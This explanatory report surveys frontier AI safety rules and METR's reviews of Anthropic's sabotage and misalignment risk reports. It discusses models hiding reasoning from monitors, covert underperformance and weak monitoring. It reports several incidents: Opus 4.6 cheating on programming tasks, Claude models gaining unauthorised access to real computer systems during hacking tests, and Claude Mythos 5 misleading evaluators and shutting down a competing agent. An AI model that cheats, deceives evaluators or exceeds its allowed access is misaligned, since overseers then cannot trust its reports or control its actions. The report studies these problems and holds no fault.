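Four sets of rules now apply to frontier developers or soon will. They differ in whether a developer has to state a claim, show its evidence or let outsiders check it.

| Rule | Claim | Evidence | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A justification for accepting the model's risks | A detailed report to the EU's AI Office | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
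| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Summaries of risk assessments | Optional, but large developers must disclose how far they used outsiders |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | No yearly audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |

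The EU's code comes closest to requiring a safety case. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI says it records why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This resembles the scope Buhl and colleagues recommend. The public sees much less than the regulator because OpenAI publishes only a summary of the framework it prepared for the code.

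California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their claims and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives companies a reason to be careful, but an outsider who has seen only a summary of a test will struggle to show that a statement about it was misleading. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

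Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits. The audits will be less useful if auditors check only that a company followed its own framework, because they could then approve a framework with badly chosen limits, a known risk in audits of military safety cases.

These rules also let developers decide how much risk is too much. OpenAI's definition of a severe risk, which it wrote to satisfy both California and the EU, includes an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but it doesn't specify a probability. Buhl and colleagues' sketch gave numbers for both the harm and its probability, so a reviewer could at least have said whether the argument met that threshold.

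### How well developers document their tests

Outsiders can't judge any of these arguments without a full description of the test. Members of an international network of government AI institutes have published advice on what to disclose. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends giving readers enough information to understand the results and use them responsibly. STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, is easier to audit against because it lists what a report should contain.

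In 2025, the main gap Reed and colleagues found with STREAM was that developers didn't say what result would change their conclusions. That gap remained in November 2026, when Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the company's second danger threshold for biology. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to get the same results without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

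thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's decision but asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic could have answered that before running the exercise. If the next model saves experts 25 days, readers won't know whether that should change the verdict, and the people deciding will have a finished model waiting for release.

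## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's claim-by-claim reviews

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published risk reports, which give its own estimates of how dangerous its models are, and has let outsiders assess the reasoning. The main outside reviewer is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. In each of five reviews up to November 2026, METR agreed that the risk was about as low as Anthropic claimed, but it was much less satisfied with the evidence.

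### A score for each claim

Anthropic wrote the first report as practice. Its policy would later require this kind of argument for more capable models, and staff wanted to find the difficulties early, as Bowman, Wagner and colleagues explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). They called it a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were estimating the existing risk and did not claim to have met a target set in advance.

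The report dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also made three general claims about Claude Opus 4, its strongest model when the work began: that it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

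METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) divides the report into 16 claims and scores them on three dimensions:

- **Adequacy of information:** did Anthropic explain its evidence clearly and include what it could easily have supplied?
- **Analytical rigour:** does the reasoning support the claim, with the right degree of confidence?
- **Agreement:** does METR think there is strong evidence for the claim, whether in the report or elsewhere?

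METR also graded each problem it found as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't overturn the main conclusion, and a critical issue probably does. METR rated a claim "Sufficient" if it had only minor issues and "Non-critical" if it had a significant one. Here are three of the 16 rows, with the claims slightly shortened.

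| Claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying Opus 4 contributes very little to catastrophic risk | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |
| The risk from Opus 4 poisoning future models' training data is small | Sufficient | Non-critical | Agree |
| Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

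The last row shows why separate scores are useful. Anthropic presented its evidence clearly, but METR doubted the conclusion Anthropic drew from it. A model might have learned to act on bad goals without writing about them, in which case a lack of suspicious written reasoning would prove little.

METR also objected to an inference Anthropic had drawn about Opus 4. Anthropic had cited how easily users could trick the model into breaking its rules as a sign that it would struggle with complex plans. METR replied that the two had almost nothing to do with each other. A checker who only compared Anthropic's sentence with its source would have missed this problem.

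METR also complained that Anthropic did not say which evidence was critical. For example, Anthropic gave three reasons for thinking that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning, but did not rank them. Readers couldn't tell whether the claim would still hold if one reason were wrong, so they didn't know which to check first.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, mostly because Anthropic revised its report. Some of these 12 issues were new, so more than 11 of the original issues were removed. METR didn't list the removed issues, so it's hard to know how often Anthropic found better evidence and how often it just softened the wording.

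### Questions about what the report left out

METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that it expected its conclusions to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would covertly make it look less capable. Another was that METR knew about any special tools or settings that brought out the model's best performance.

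Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's monitors read this text for signs of trouble. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the text becomes less trustworthy. One of Anthropic's initial answers was that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report.

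METR wanted to test Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but managed to interview only one before publication. That person's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's. But if one in ten of the relevant staff had known about a problem, a single interview would have had only a 10% chance of reaching someone who knew. METR could publish its questions but not Anthropic's answers.

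### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of the report and asked METR to comment on the removals. METR applied four tests:

- **Scope:** how much did Anthropic remove, and what kind of information was it?
- **Justification:** does METR accept the reasons that Anthropic gave in public?
- **Balance:** do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in knowing?
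- **Materiality:** does a removed passage bear on any point where METR disagrees with the report?

Anthropic handled redactions well in the first report. It removed fairly little, marked each gap where it occurred, and what it withheld was mostly technical detail that competitors could use. But METR's view depended on some of the hidden facts about how Opus 4 differed from other models, so METR asked for a public summary of them. Anthropic added some details and disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power.

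In March 2026, METR applied the same tests to five redactions in a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It thought all five were reasonable, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

These tests cover only text that Anthropic wrote and then removed, not evidence that it never put in the report. In the March review, METR dropped three issues because of what Anthropic had told it privately. One concerned a test that Anthropic had described as too unreliable to use, without giving the score. METR withdrew that complaint after Anthropic confirmed that the score was low. In May, METR had no specific redactions to judge, but the section it was reviewing relied heavily on unpublished material.

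### The March 2026 review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6, meaning actions that conflict with its developers' intentions, was very low but not negligible. METR had two major disagreements with Anthropic about the evidence.

One of METR's concerns was that Anthropic's tests for misalignment might not be sensitive enough. Many used artificial situations that the model could probably recognise as tests. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the tests had missed. For example, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs on one set of long programming tasks. Tests that miss this kind of cheating may also miss more serious misbehaviour, though cheating at programming is far less serious than catastrophic sabotage.

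METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had hardly any evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and the next review focused mainly on that survey.

During this review, Anthropic told METR that some of Anthropic's experiments on the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had flawed methods, and that the true scores were probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but also slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. METR's response was sensible, even though correcting these flaws helped Anthropic's case.

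METR also found a better way to handle revisions. It published one review of the draft it received in February and another of Anthropic's March revision, and listed every issue it had removed: two significant ones, six minor ones and one that private correspondence had already settled. METR recommends that readers use the review of the February draft, which shows the argument as Anthropic first made it.

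### Right about the risk, without enough evidence

METR published its third review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, in May 2026. It covers the part of a broader February risk report in which Anthropic discussed the danger that a model could lead to a catastrophe by automating scientific research, including AI research. METR scores the main steps of the argument separately, and the middle column of the table translates those steps into Toulmin's terms.

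| Step in Anthropic's argument | Role | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Datum | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Warrant | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Claim | Agree |

METR therefore accepted the starting point and the conclusion but wasn't sure that the second followed from the first. It found significant problems with the reasoning at all three steps.

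METR had two doubts about the warrant. First, Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields because it assumed that a model unable to automate AI research couldn't automate dangerous work in biology or computer security either. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. Second, METR pointed out that AI could do great harm before it automated everything. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, AI progress could still speed up enormously.

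### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

The evidence for the first step was even weaker. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's own tests of autonomy, so these tests could no longer show that an ability was absent. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey, in which it asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

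The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have been the same if all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low. METR thought it would have helped to add an option such as "under 1%" or to let people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Three said such a replacement was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure.

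But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger, so it could correct only mistakes that overstated the danger. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question.

One of the five never directly said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. This in effect counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said the accurate summary was that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered.

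METR had missed this too. In March it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones, and it learned otherwise only from later correspondence. By then, two documents had used the survey as evidence, and a reader who compared METR's March review with Anthropic's figures would have found no discrepancy.

The wording of the survey may also have influenced the answers. Its opening line called it one of Anthropic's main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher danger level, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Staff could easily guess which answer their employer expected, and Lerner and Tetlock found that people tend to agree with an audience whose views they know.

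METR considered the small sample only a minor issue. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random and all of them had said no from the start, up to about 17% of staff might have disagreed (the upper limit at 95% confidence). But surveying 160 people would not have fixed the survey, because the lowest possible answer would still have been "below 50%". METR's earlier trials with software developers also made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their own work.

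### Where METR's confidence came from

METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate to establish" that the risk was very low, but it agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the original report.

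Anthropic didn't have the evidence from those months of public use when it wrote the report in February. As with the CIA's judgement about the 2016 election, later evidence can't show that Anthropic had good grounds at the time. This evidence also became available only because the company had already released the model. It is good evidence about Opus 4.6 but much weaker evidence about a more capable successor, much as the Nimrod's early flights were poor evidence about the aircraft after its refuelling equipment changed.

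A reader who looked only at METR's table could miss its main finding. The claim that the risk was very low scored "Agree", and in the updated review the information behind it scored "Sufficient", which means that Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly, not that there was enough of it. METR also graded no issue as critical, because it uses that grade only for problems that make it disagree with the conclusion, and other evidence had already persuaded it. METR wrote that without that evidence it would have asked for much more information and might well have graded some issues as critical.

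The grades therefore depend on both what the developer wrote and what the reviewer already knows. METR could fix this by adding a fourth score for whether the report's evidence alone supports the claim.

Similarly, a developer can reduce the number of issues in a review by revising its report, without learning anything new about its model. METR removed one significant and one minor issue from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to mention the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. These changes made the report more accurate but did not make the survey better evidence.

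### An incident that an earlier search had missed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

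That search had missed some transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff noticed this in August while preparing transcripts to share with METR. When they reviewed the missed transcripts, they found one more incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring, but all four came from tests built by one outside partner, so they are weak evidence that the search would catch a different kind of incident. Anthropic also used Claude to look for misconduct by Claude, and METR had recommended in March that Anthropic use several different models for important reviews.

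The January incident happened before Anthropic wrote its February reports. In March, METR gave some weight to the public having used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. The January case occurred in a test, so it doesn't contradict that, but it shows that the strength of "no known incidents" as evidence depends on how thoroughly people have looked for them. METR had made this point in its first review, when it advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents if it wanted to use their absence as evidence.

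### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, sets out eight numbered claims about misalignment, several with subclaims. Many state a likelihood, from "very unlikely" to "likely". A separate section lists ways the assessment could be wrong, much as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Another contains a review by Claude, which can hardly count as independent because the report assesses the danger from Claude models.

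Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence might still support the old rating. ITmedia, a Japanese technology news site, attributes the change to how the models behaved in deliberately extreme tests. In some, Claude Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work, and in one experiment it shut down a competing AI agent.

Anthropic also revised an earlier judgement about chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR had not reviewed the chemical and biological sections of the February report, and might not have found the gap if it had. But a reader who had heard that METR agreed with "the risk report" could easily have assumed that an outside reviewer had checked those sections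 too.

### What the withheld examples changed

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and say they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

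That reason will get weaker as models become more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In March, METR had said that redacted information had little influence on its conclusions, but by October the omissions were making the public evidence more favorable than the full evidence. Readers know this only because METR told them, and they still can't judge how serious the examples were.

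METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

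METR published this review alongside a study that found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reasons given were that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

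The second reason is serious, because publishing the evidence for this risk could increase it. It also means that giving reviewers more access doesn't necessarily help the public check anything. METR saw more in November than in May, but outsiders can probably check less of what it concluded.

### How independent is METR?

Anthropic had some control over all five reviews. The table shows what METR has disclosed about it.

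| Review | Anthropic's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | To review the text before publication | No changes |
| March 2026 | To redact or veto | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
| May 2026 | To redact or veto | No redactions |
| October 2026 | To redact or veto | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| November 2026 | To redact non-public information | METR described the redactions that mattered to its conclusions |

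A veto can influence reviewers even if the company never uses it, since they may soften a finding to get it published. During the March and May reviews, METR could tell people it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if it then said nothing. This protection is sensible and takes little effort. METR has also said it wants to remove the general veto.

SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that it isn't. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre which hosts some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties. The article also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

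The concern about social ties is fair, although METR's reviews have become more critical over time, which one wouldn't expect from a reviewer trying to please Anthropic. The point about authority seems stronger. As thezvi notes, Anthropic's policy commits the company only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews from outsiders. METR can publish criticism, but it can't require Anthropic to respond or to provide the next report.

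In October, Anthropic gave a METR team employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes reactions from people at security companies. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said six people cannot audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news of the week.

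Six reviewers could do much more if Anthropic identified the claims its conclusions depend on, as METR asked in 2025. They would still have to look beyond those claims for problems the company hadn't noticed. Having a second organisation grade the same report would also help, because individual graders often disagreed in the Melbourne experiment with intelligence reports.

### What the reports and reviews cost

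METR's first review took ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October 2025. For the March review, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, some of which led to several rounds of messages. In a reply that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the company's long reports among the costly things it had done for safety.

The August report also takes a long time to read. At three minutes a page, its 186 pages would take more than nine hours. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases had become too thick for anyone to use. Numbered claims make this report easier to navigate than those were, but few people outside the field will get through it.

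Delay may be the most serious drawback. Bowman and colleagues put thoroughness ahead of speed, so their October report described the risks of the previous summer. The October and November reviews also dealt with models as they stood in mid-July. METR's May review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that Anthropic had announced in April. Amodei says the company already had models of that class in February.

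Anthropic could reduce the delay by giving METR the evidence for each claim as soon as it was ready, instead of waiting for a complete draft. But METR might then check claims that Anthropic later dropped.

### Did any decision change?

The clearest effect was on training. Bowman and colleagues write that the first report and its reviews supported changes to how Anthropic trained models, intended to keep the models' written reasoning honest and easy to monitor. The doubtful checklist answer was about the same subject, so METR's question may have contributed to these changes. Bowman and colleagues also write that the report and reviews led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of how sabotage could happen.

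The changes apparently didn't solve the problem. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists topics from the August 2026 report, including Anthropic exposing models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot" and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

There is no sign that a METR review has delayed or stopped the release of a model, and the timing made that very unlikely. Opus 4.6 was already in public use when METR reviewed the reports about it, and METR counted that use as evidence. A review that late can improve the next report or the next model's training, but it can't inform the decision to release.

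The November review may test whether Anthropic will act on a disagreement. McCandlish said the company would soon publish its own analysis of how fast its AI was progressing, including where it stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. If Anthropic accepts that its models had crossed the early warning threshold by July, it will have to explain why it did not say so in its August report.
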